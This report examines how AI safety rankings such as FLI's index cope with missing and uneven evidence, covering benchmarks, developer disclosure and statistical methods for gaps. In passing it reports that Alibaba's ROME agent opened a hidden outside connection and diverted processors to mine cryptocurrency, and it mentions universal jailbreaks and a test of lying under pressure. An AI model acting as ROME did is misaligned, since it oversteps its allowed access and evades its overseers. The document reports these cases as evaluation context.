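The grading sheets also contain a mistake that may have helped Alibaba Cloud. They list survey answers under its name about emergency drills and the ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, but Alibaba didn't answer the survey. The answers probably came from Z.ai, which appears just above Alibaba in the sheet and which FLI praises elsewhere for its preparations for incidents.

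### Benchmarks run by outsiders

FLI assesses the models' behaviour using results from four outside sources. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests, including one of resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). Stanford also runs AIR-Bench, which uses 5,694 tests to measure how often a model appropriately refuses requests. TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to assess qualities such as truthfulness and privacy. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) averages six tests, one of which measures whether a model lies under pressure.

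| Company | Model tested | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | CAIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | – | – | – | – |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 (five of six tests) |
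| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Eight companies have benchmark results from every source, and Meta has none. Yet Meta answered the survey and published a long safety report, while Mistral and DeepSeek told FLI nothing. Outsiders can test a model without its developer's cooperation if they have access to it, and Mistral, DeepSeek and Z.ai make that easy by releasing their models' weights. The benchmarks therefore make up for some of the unevenness in the other evidence.

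FLI marks Meta's cells "Not available" without giving a reason. Its reviewers had to base Meta's D- for Current Harms on the other five indicators. One reviewer mentioned the $375 million that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay over child safety.

Even when a score is reported, the result may be incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, the part of HELM Safety that tests for social bias, although guessing among BBQ's three options would give about 0.33. BBQ counts only exact matches, so the model may have answered in the wrong format. Gemini's HELM Safety average of 0.87 must exclude that zero. Mistral's model also scored worse than guessing on BBQ, at 0.14, but its average includes that score. Excluding it would raise Mistral's average from 0.67 to about 0.80, level with DeepSeek's. Gemini's AIR-Bench average also looks wrong, because it is lower than all four category scores it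 should summarise.

The grades also mix evidence about different versions of a model. For xAI, FLI used Grok 4.1 for dangerous capabilities, Grok 4.2 for privacy and watermarking, and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks. Nobody has shown that these versions behave alike, so results for one may not hold for the others.

### What developers report themselves

Companies could publish comparable results themselves, but few do. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, looked at what developers had reported about seven models, one each from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Almost all the developers gave results on well-known tests of general ability, such as programming and science questions. Most results were missing for nine benchmarks of what the report calls responsible AI, which cover areas such as bias, security,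 truthfulness and manipulation. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to jailbreaks.

Stanford HAI warns against concluding that the companies ignore these risks. They do test their models internally, but they rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some risks are hard to measure consistently, since a measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for a medical one. But this doesn't explain the lack of comparable results for jailbreaks, which researchers can test in much the same way on any model. HarmBench, one of the nine benchmarks, is also part of HELM Safety, and FLI's sheets give HarmBench results for models from eight of its nine companies. The scores range from 0.47 for Mistral to 0.99 for OpenAI and Alibaba, so the test does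 show differences between companies.

### Dangerous capabilities and outside testers

For other kinds of evidence, graders depend much more on the developer. Companies run dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could cause a disaster or help someone cause one. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5.5 on 108 short-answer questions about laboratory protocols and compared the results with those of 19 people with PhDs. FLI's sheets cover five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automating AI research, scheming and other misaligned behaviour, and manipulation.

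The table below shows how many areas each company published an assessment in and how many outside organisations it named as testers or advisers before release.

| Company | Model | Survey answered | Outside benchmarks (of 4) | Dangerous-capability areas (of 5) | Outside organisations named | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 4 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
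| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 4 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Yes | 0 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Yes | 4 | 0 | None commissioned | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | No | 4 | 0 | No information | No |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | No | 4 | 4 | No information | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 | No | 4 | 0 | No information | No |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | No | 4 | 0 | No information | No |

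(The model named is the one in FLI's sheets on dangerous capabilities. The benchmarks sometimes used a later version.)

The four companies with the most evidence of their own are also the top four in FLI's ranking. This may be because safer companies have more evidence to show, or because reviewers give companies higher scores simply for having more visible evidence.

FLI found nothing for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral on any of the six indicators in its Risk Assessment domain, so their coverage there is zero under any weighting. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have some evidence for their current models on four of the six. With equal weights, their coverage is 67%, just above the European Commission's rule of thumb of 65%.

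Reviewers gave the three companies with no evidence an F, as they did Z.ai. On FLI's scale for this domain, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". The first phrase fairly describes what these companies have published, but the second is a claim about how dangerous their products are, which a lack of evidence can't establish.

The counts also make companies look more alike than they are. Meta spent 19 pages of its safety report on chemical and biological risk, while xAI covered those risks and cyberattacks in two pages of its model card and did not assign its model a risk level. Z.ai published a score for how well GLM-5 finds software vulnerabilities, but FLI did not treat it as a risk assessment because Z.ai presented it as a measure of the model's ability.

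The numbers of outside organisations are even less comparable, because one thorough test could easily be worth more than several narrow ones. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examined both cyber capabilities and misaligned behaviour. Meta named eight organisations, but four of them worked on biosecurity, where their roles included planning experiments and interpreting results as well as testing.

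Two of the six indicators are empty for every company. No company had an outsider check the quality of its safety evaluations, and none ran a human uplift trial on the model in the index. In such a trial, researchers give some people access to a model and others only ordinary resources, then compare how well the two groups do on a task relevant to causing harm. Anthropic had run trials with the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, and Panoplia Laboratories had tested how much several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with practical laboratory work. FLI mentions these trials in its sheets but asks about current models, so a company can lose credit for expensive research when it releases an update. A gap doesn't change the companies' order if it affects them all equally.

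### Bad news is uneven too

Graders also know more about some companies' failures than others'. FLI's new indicator on safety incidents lists several deaths and violent crimes connected to ChatGPT, many of them reported in lawsuits or criminal investigations. Its entry for Z.ai contains one complaint that the company collected too much personal data, and its entry for Mistral is about hackers who stole the company's code.

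ChatGPT has an enormous number of users and may really have contributed to more harm, but journalists and lawyers also watch OpenAI more closely. According to Stanford HAI, the AI Incident Database, a widely used public record, leans towards English-language media and prominent cases, and may underrepresent less accessible regions. A grader who relies on such sources will probably miss more incidents in China than in the United States.

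Disclosure can also count against a company. Alibaba's only listed incident involves an experimental agent called ROME, which opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's researchers reported this in a paper. If they hadn't, the company might have had no incidents listed. FLI's reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly, which reduces the penalty for disclosing it.

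The same difficulty arises with whistleblowing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. A lack of complaints could mean that employees are content or that they have no safe way to complain.

### Why evidence is missing

When FLI found nothing, it usually wrote "Not mentioned", "Not specified" or "No public mention". A reader often has to guess why the information is missing, although what they can conclude about safety depends on the reason.

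Sometimes a company *never ran the test*. Z.ai's answer about outside testing and Anthropic's decision not to include uplift trials in its assessment of Opus 4.7 are clear examples. Graders then know what happened and can fairly mark the company down if they think the test was important.

In other cases, somebody ran the test but didn't publish the results. OpenAI told FLI that some testers, including the American and British government institutes, sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private. Confidentiality agreements also cover pre-release results. The public can't tell whether the unpublished results are good or bad.

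Outsiders may also have lacked *access*. There is often no public record of an outright refusal, because a tester who never saw the model has nothing to publish. Partial access is easier to document. Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave outside testers at most three weeks of continuous access before release and limited how many queries they could make. Lack of access might partly explain Meta's empty benchmark cells, since Meta has not released the weights of Muse Spark. There must be other reasons too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also keep the weights of their best models private, and outsiders have tested all three.

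Some indicators don't apply to every company. FLI records whether companies have submitted a report on their safety practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 group of rich democracies. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai haven't submitted one, but FLI notes that they are not based in a G7 country. Meta, Mistral and xAI are based in G7 countries and haven't submitted one either. Graders can learn something about these three companies' willingness to disclose from their missing reports, but the Chinese companies' missing reports mostly reflect where the companies are based.

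If an indicator measures whether a company publishes a document, a missing document may be a finding rather than a gap in the evidence. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have no public safety framework, although Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to publish one. A missing framework can keep a company out of one ranking and put it near the bottom of another. SaferAI grades only written frameworks, so it can't grade these four companies. FLI gave Mistral and DeepSeek an F for Safety Frameworks, while Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams.

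FLI sometimes interprets a company's silence favourably. On one indicator, if a company doesn't say whether outsiders can retrain its best model or download its weights, FLI assumes that they can't, which is the safer possibility.

### Chinese companies

Evidence may also exist in another legal system, where graders used to American practice won't look for it. FLI acknowledged in 2025 that its index scored companies on self-governance and information-sharing, norms that are much less prominent in Chinese business. It added that Chinese companies rely less on voluntary commitments because China already regulates advanced AI. A Chinese company might therefore satisfy a regulator without publishing the kind of policy that an American company might use to show it takes a risk seriously.

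The 2026 edition keeps FLI's earlier guide to Chinese rules and summarizes the relevant ones at the start of each domain's grading sheet. Chinese companies have to file information about their algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content, among other duties. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. FLI has also added American state laws to its existing summary of European rules, so reviewers can now see companies' legal obligations in all three places. FLI let reviewers decide how much any of this should affect a grade.

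The guide helps most where Chinese law addresses the same practice as an indicator. On watermarking, FLI entered "Yes" for all three Chinese companies because a national standard requires them to label AI-generated material and the government enforces it. For Western companies, FLI looked for signs that they had adopted a watermark, and found none at xAI or Mistral. The fines are large enough that it's reasonable to guess the Chinese companies comply, but a legal duty is weaker evidence than checking for the labels.

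Chinese law explains much less when it comes to catastrophic risks. FLI found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses them. Shenzhen requires assessments of high-risk AI, but its law doesn't apply to Z.ai in Beijing or to DeepSeek and Alibaba in Zhejiang province. A draft standard from Shanghai mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but its specific testing requirements focus on cyberattacks. So there is little reason to think Chinese regulators hold the dangerous-capability results that FLI couldn't find, though the companies may have run such tests voluntarily.

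The reviewers seem to have been unsure how to treat regulation. FLI says Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades for frameworks and governance largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, which suggests that the guide raised those grades. But it also criticises the Chinese companies for deferring to the government on existential risk, which it calls "complete passivity". A company can reasonably rely on detailed laws for labelling images and still deserve criticism for having no plan of its own for issues the law doesn't cover.

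Nationality can't explain most of the differences. Z.ai answered the survey, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are subject to the same national laws, did not. Mistral, which is French and has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, disclosed about as little as DeepSeek.

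## What do missing results do to a ranking?

Anyone who ranks companies on such uneven evidence has to decide how to handle the gaps, and the usual methods can produce different winners from the same results. Suppose three companies are ranked on four equally weighted safety tests, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. Company A has results for all four tests, B for two and C for three.

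| Company | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 85 | 75 | – | – |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | – |

A grader could deal with the gaps in at least five ways:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average what exists | 65 | 80 | 70 | B, C, A | A company would do as well on its missing tests as on the others |
| Count gaps as zero | 65 | 40 | 52.5 | A, C, B | Every missing result is the worst possible |
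| Use only tests that all three took | 75 | 80 | 70 | B, A, C | The shared tests represent the rest |
| Rank only complete records | 65 | – | – | A alone | Readers can do without B and C |
| Bound each gap | 65 | 40 to 90 | 52.5 to 77.5 | None | Scores lie between 0 and 100 |

B comes first under two of these rules and last under another, although nothing about the companies has changed.

Averaging only the available results in effect gives B an 80 on Tests 3 and 4, where A scored 60 and 50. If those tests are harder than the others, B benefits from not having taken them. Developers can also gain by withholding low scores. If A withheld its last two results, its average would rise from 65 to 75 and it would overtake C.

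Counting gaps as zero removes that temptation, because a company can never gain by hiding a result. But the zeros can outweigh the real results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open AI models can help explain closed ones, replaced values that the closed models did not return with a value just beyond the most extreme real one. This lowered a median measure of agreement between open and closed models from 0.404 to 0.165. Pairs of open models had no gaps and scored 0.399 either way, so the filled-in values caused the drop. Zero is also not always a bad score. On the Center for AI Safety's tests, lower numbers are better, so a zero in Meta's empty cell would make its model look like the safest of all.

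The two rules that discard data are fairer to the companies they keep. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, ranks only models that have completed every task, so each one faces the same conditions. Under this rule, no company could be ranked in FLI's Risk Assessment domain, since two of the six indicators are empty for every company. Even a few gaps can exclude several models. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of eight models' preferences, only 5.3% of 3,000 results could not be scored, but these belonged to three of the models, and the largest complete set of results that covered every question left out all three.

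### How far a gap can move a score

A grader can find the range of a company's possible scores by filling in each missing result first with the lowest possible score and then with the highest. B could score anywhere from 40 to 90 and C anywhere from 52.5 to 77.5, while A stays at 65. These ranges allow all six possible orders of the three companies, so the companies can't be ranked from these results.

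The general rule is simple. Let m be the share of the weight for which results are missing, let the scale run from L to U, and let P be the weighted sum of the results that exist. The overall score S then satisfies

P + mL ≤ S ≤ P + mU

and the range is m(U − L) wide. In words, *a missing share m widens the possible score by m times the length of the scale*. B lacks half the weight, so its range is 50 points wide, and C lacks a quarter, so its range is 25. Because coverage is 1 − m, a company that only just meets the European Commission's rule of thumb of 65% still has a range of 35 points.

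Missing results don't always prevent a ranking. One company is certainly ahead of another when its lowest possible score is above the other's highest possible score. If A had scored 95 on every test, it would be ahead of B even if B got full marks on all the tests where its results are missing.

Differences between companies' scores are often smaller than the range a missing result creates. FLI's scale runs from 0 to 4.3 and each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, so one missing domain creates a range about 0.72 points wide, which is more than Anthropic's 0.65-point lead over Google DeepMind. If FLI's reviewers had left Alibaba Cloud's empty Risk Assessment domain open instead of grading it F, the company's overall score could have been anywhere from roughly its present 0.87 to nearly 1.6, and Meta, with 1.32, would no longer be clearly ahead of it.

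These bounds are wider than most people's uncertainty, since few people believe that Alibaba deserves an A+ for risk assessments it has not published. A grader can use narrower limits, but should then publish and defend them. For example, if B's missing results must lie between 40 and 80, its overall score lies between 60 and 80. That range is much narrower than 40 to 90, but it still doesn't settle whether B is better than A.

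### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Whether it is reasonable to assume more depends on why the results are missing. Researchers still use a classification that the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1976, though the names of its categories are easy to confuse.

Results are *missing completely at random* if the cause has nothing to do with the companies or their performance. For example, a server may crash halfway through a test, or a grader who can afford only half the tests may choose them at random. Such gaps make a score less precise, but they don't systematically favour any company.

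Results are *missing at random* if the reason they are missing is related to something the grader can see, and to nothing else that affects the result. Suppose access to closed models costs more, so a university tests most open models but only a few closed ones, which it picks without regard to how safe they are. If closed models tend to be safer, the average safety score of the tested models will be too low to represent all models. The grader can correct for this by using the tested closed models to estimate how the untested ones would have done.

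Results are *missing not at random* if the reason they are missing is related to the results themselves, even after the grader accounts for everything visible. For example, a company might publish its good results and withhold the bad ones. No correction based only on the published results is reliable in this case, because those results are skewed in the company's favor.

B's two gaps look the same in the table of results whether a server crashed, the company had no money for more tests, or it did badly and withheld the results. A grader has to find out the reason another way, for instance by asking the company or checking whether outsiders had access to the model.

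The same gap can belong to different kinds depending on what the score is meant to measure. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated all three kinds of missing data for AI benchmarks. They list safety refusals among the causes of completely random gaps, alongside slow connections and query limits, but later give questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of gaps that are not random. Both classifications can be right. If a model occasionally refuses a maths problem because a word in it looks suspicious, the refusal is mostly noise in a measure of mathematical ability, whereas a refusal may be the behaviour that a safety score is meant to capture.

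### The CyberGym refusals

SaferAI ran into this problem in 2026 when it compared Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 with leading closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete its test of the model on CyberGym, a benchmark of hacking skill.

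A spreadsheet would show a result for GLM-5.2 and a blank for Claude. The blank exists only because Claude refused to do the dangerous work, which makes it some of the best safety evidence in the comparison.

None of the usual rules for missing results handles refusals well. Suppose an overall safety score includes CyberGym and treats a low hacking score as safer, but Claude refuses the test. If the grader leaves the test out for Claude, Claude gets no credit for refusing. If the grader estimates the missing result from Claude's performance on other programming tests, Claude will look like a highly capable hacker and lose points. Entering a zero gives Claude full credit but wrongly implies that it lacks the skill. The skill still matters because people can sometimes get around refusals. The Next Web reports that testers at FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many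 kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It is better to measure ability and willingness separately. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, did this in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). To measure ability, it tested three American models with the safeguards around them switched off, which made refusals less common. To measure willingness, it gave the versions that the public uses ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and counted how many messages, up to a maximum of 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. A model that refuses or is blocked immediately gets a low score on this measure instead of a missing result.

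CAISI's results also show that a refusal rate depends on the requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 questions that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten attack-writing tasks, which did not openly state one. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing therefore applies only to the tasks SaferAI chose.

Refusals will leave more missing results for some companies than for others. The UK's AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. Models with strong safeguards are the most likely to have missing results on tests of dangerous skills, and a grader who marks down every missing result will penalise them for their safeguards. SaferAI presumably had no version of Claude with fewer safeguards, and most outside testers won't have one either.

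### When a gap should count as zero

Zero is the right score when the grader has established that something isn't there. For example, a company without a published safety framework should score zero on an indicator of whether it has published one.

Zero is usually the wrong score for a test that nobody has run, since the result might have been good. A careful grader can use two indicators. The first covers whether the company ran the test, and gets a zero if it didn't. The second covers what the test found, and stays blank if there is no result. FLI's F for Risk Assessment doesn't separate whether the company ran tests from what they found.

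School testing has a similar distinction. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, used to mark every unanswered question as wrong. *Exploring the Multiverse of Analytical Decisions in Scaling Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* explains that since 2015 PISA has treated questions a student never reached at the end as if they weren't on the test, but still marks skipped questions as wrong. Some specialists think a missing answer should never count as wrong. Others think that whether it should is a scoring decision that data can't settle. The choice can change countries' ranks if students in some countries leave more questions blank or do so for different reasons.

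The second group's argument also applies to companies. An organisation may announce in advance that companies will earn no points for results they don't disclose, in order to encourage disclosure. This is a legitimate policy, and averaging only the available results would discourage disclosure. But a score produced under this policy measures a mixture of safety and openness, and its publisher should label it that way.

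### Linking companies through shared tests

More ambitious methods estimate the missing results. If several companies have taken both an easy test and a hard one, a grader can work out how much harder the hard test is and adjust the scores of companies that took only one.

In the three-company example, A and C both average 70 on the three tests they share. A simple linking model therefore treats them as equally good and predicts that C would have got 50 on Test 4, as A did. B beat A by an average of 5 points on their shared tests and beat C by 10, so the model puts B 7.5 points above both. It predicts 72.5 for B on Test 3 and 57.5 on Test 4. The overall scores are then 72.5 for B and 65 each for A and C. This is more sensible than giving B an 80 on tests that A found hard, but it assumes that the gap between any two companies is the same number of points on every test.

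*Item response models*, which come from school and psychological testing, use the same idea with a better description of how scores behave. CAISI used one to compare 35 models on 15 benchmarks. Each AI model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, its chance of answering correctly is 50%, and that chance approaches 100% as ability rises. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known answers. A model that gets half of a hard test right can therefore rank above one that gets half of an easy test right, even if they never took the same test. CAISI also used its item response model to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on one hacking benchmark from a subset of the questions. It marked that number as an estimate and left another of DeepSeek's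 hacking results blank.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar statistical model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It used 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and the resulting ranking still broadly matched people's experience of the models. Like the simplest linking model, the method assumes that each AI model has a single ability. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't true. Claude models did better than predicted on programming and worse on a test that involved images.

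Another approach is to combine ranks and ignore the size of the scores. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to do this for language systems that were not all tested on the same tasks. For each task, the method considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results. On Test 3, C beat A and B's result is missing, so B could be first, second or third. B is above A in two of these three rankings and above C in one, so B gets 2/3 of a win over A and 1/3 of a win over C. If two companies both lack a result, each gets half a win over the other.

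The method then adds up the wins across all tests, which is called a *Borda count*. If the tie between A and C on Test 2 counts as half a win for each, B gets 6 points, C about 3.2 and A about 2.8. A's result on Test 4 makes no difference, because no other developer has a result to compare it with. Using ranks avoids having to convert tests with different scales to a common one, but it counts a win by one point as much as a win by forty.

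Himmi and colleagues tested their method by randomly deleting scores from four real collections of benchmarks. Their rankings stayed closer to the original than those produced by averaging, especially when between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing. The two methods agreed on the best system in only 10% to 52% of the rankings in this experiment, depending on the collection. Under their formula for confidence intervals, with the confidence setting at 0.1, a system would also have to beat another on at least five shared tests, without losing any, to count as better.

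More recent methods can fill in much larger tables. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some known scores and predicted them from the rest, half the predictions were within 4.6 points of the real score. Such predictions are useful for deciding which tests to run next, but Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails, which a prediction may miss.

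### Why linking needs overlap

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) explains that to predict how a model would do on a test it has never taken, a grader needs that model's results on other tests and other models' results on the missing test. Some of those other models must also have results on the other tests, so that the grader can connect the two sets.

The item response formula shows why, because it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Suppose American companies take one set of tests, Chinese companies take another, and no company takes tests from both. Adding 10 to the ability of every Chinese company and to the difficulty of every test they took would leave all the predicted scores the same. The data therefore fit equally well whether the Chinese companies are much better than the American ones or much worse. The software may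 still produce a ranking. For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues use a standard technique that pulls estimates towards a default value, and if the two groups had no tests in common, the comparison between them would come from that default.

Having only a few results that link a test to the others isn't much better than having none. In the three-company example, only A took Test 4, so the predictions for B and C on that test depend entirely on A's score of 50. If A did unusually badly, the model would overestimate the test's difficulty and predict scores for B and C that are too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks to avoid this sort of problem.

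Developers rarely report the same safety tests, so safety scores have fewer shared results to draw on than scores for general ability. Strong models also tend to do well on both mathematics and programming, but it's less clear how well one safety test predicts another. Among the eight companies with benchmark results in FLI's sheets, Z.ai had the highest score on AIR-Bench but only the sixth-highest on HELM Safety. If its HELM Safety result had been missing, an estimate based on its AIR-Bench result would have been much too high.

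### What linking can't fix

Suppose B did take Tests 3 and 4, scored 40 and 30, and decided not to publish. Its true average is 57.5, below A's 65, but the linking model estimates 72.5 and ranks B first. Better estimates of test difficulty won't fix this, because the model assumes that B's published results are typical of B, when B published them because they were unusually good. Of the methods discussed here, only the bounds remain correct, since 57.5 lies between 40 and 90.

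Researchers have seen the same errors in simulations of school tests. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* considers students whose chance of skipping a question depends on whether they would have got it right. In realistic conditions, marking skipped questions as wrong is likely to make a country's average too low. Models that treat a skipped question as uninformative, after allowing for the student's general ability and tendency to skip, are likely to make the average too high. In the study's reanalysis of the 2018 PISA mathematics results, some countries' averages changed substantially with the treatment of missing answers.

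Linking can work even when gaps depend on the result. In one simulation, Qu and colleagues hid every wrong answer to a random selection of questions. A widely used program for item response models produced no estimates, but the researchers' own method still put the models in nearly the right order. However, the simulation hid failures in the same way for every model and left the other questions complete, so a strong model still had more correct answers to show than a weak one. Companies that publish their failures don't have this protection against a rival that hides them.

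Many tests of these methods don't address the problem because they remove data at random. Himmi and colleagues deleted random scores, and *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) removes random models to imitate incomplete reporting. Passing such a test shows only that a method can handle the easiest kind of missing data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented in their table, which violates the assumption behind the usual mathematical guarantees. They could check their predictions only against published scores, because cells that were empty to begin with have no known score to compare with. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own benchmark data.

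Statisticians can instead model why results go missing, with the chance that a result is missing depending on the result itself. PISA's researchers can try this with hundreds of thousands of students. With nine companies, the answer would depend almost entirely on what the grader assumed about the companies' motives, so having someone independent run the missing test would be far better.

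## What happens when companies supply the evidence about themselves?

Independent tests are rare, so most safety scores rely on companies' own reports, survey answers and tests of their models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. These limits would matter less if companies had strong reasons to reveal everything, and a well-known argument in economics concludes that they do.

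### The argument that silence gives a company away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know a box can hold up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many are inside. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, because anyone can open the box after the sale and count. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on the label, a sensible buyer concludes there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, so even a monopolist with a poor product reveals the truth.

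The same reasoning applies to test results. Suppose five companies have scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test, and none has published its score. Readers who know only the average assume that each company scored 50. The companies with 90 and 70 would look better if they published, so they do. The average among the silent companies is now 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, and the company with 30 publishes. Only the worst company is still silent, and readers can work out that it scored 10. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the result independently in the same year.

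A grader could correctly give every silent company the lowest mark if disclosures were free to make and easy to check, and if readers knew that the evidence existed and assumed the worst when they didn't see it. None of these conditions fully holds for AI companies.

### Where the argument fails

*Disclosure can be costly.* Suppose that results are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that publishing one costs a company the equivalent of c points. If every company below some threshold t stays silent, the silent companies average t/2. A company exactly at the threshold gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, so

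t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c

If publishing a result harms a company as much as losing 10 points would, companies that scored below 20 stay silent. Unravelling then stops before every company has disclosed, and the missing results are the worst ones. In practice, the harm from publishing differs between companies, so a silent company may have a good result and an unusually strong reason to keep it private. For example, a detailed report on testing a model for biological weapons risks could help somebody build such a weapon.

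Some statements are hard to check. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. A company's claim that its safeguards are robust has the same weakness. Grossman showed that a warranty can sometimes replace a checkable statement. Buyers can't inspect how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can see whether it breaks down, and a maker of bad cars can't afford to guarantee them against breakdowns. Warranties don't help much with catastrophic risks, because the failure may happen only once and no company could pay for the damage.

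*Readers may not know whether the evidence exists.* This is probably the most important exception for AI, and its effect is easy to work out. Results are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, but only a share p of companies has run the test, and outsiders can't tell which. Silence now has an innocent explanation, so companies with bad results can hide among those with none. The threshold below which a company hides its result is

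t = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If three quarters of companies have run the test, the threshold t is about 33. Of every four companies, two publish, one hides a result below 33, and one has nothing to publish. The hidden results average about 17 and the untested companies would average 50, so a grader should estimate about 33 for a silent company, not zero or 50. As p, the share of companies that have run the test, approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero, which is Grossman's result. A grader can therefore learn more from silence by first finding out who has run the test, and a survey can ask this without requesting the results.

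*Readers may also trust silence too much.* Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman's buyers do, receivers would treat silence as a 1, and senders with any other number would reveal it.

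Senders instead revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Senders had good reason to stay silent, because they predicted receivers' guesses accurately on average. Such a situation can last. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 when a sender is silent, senders with a 1 or a 2 do better by hiding it. The true average behind the silence is then 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high on average.

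The receivers trusted too much when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of safety scores are in a worse position, since they may never learn what a silent company knew. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure, which cites the experiment, recommends that policymakers help customers interpret a company's silence. Score publishers could do the same by printing "company did not answer" next to a grade.

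### Choosing which results to publish

A company can mislead by choosing which results to publish. The best-documented case in AI concerns ability, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the leaderboard had allowed a few large developers to test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

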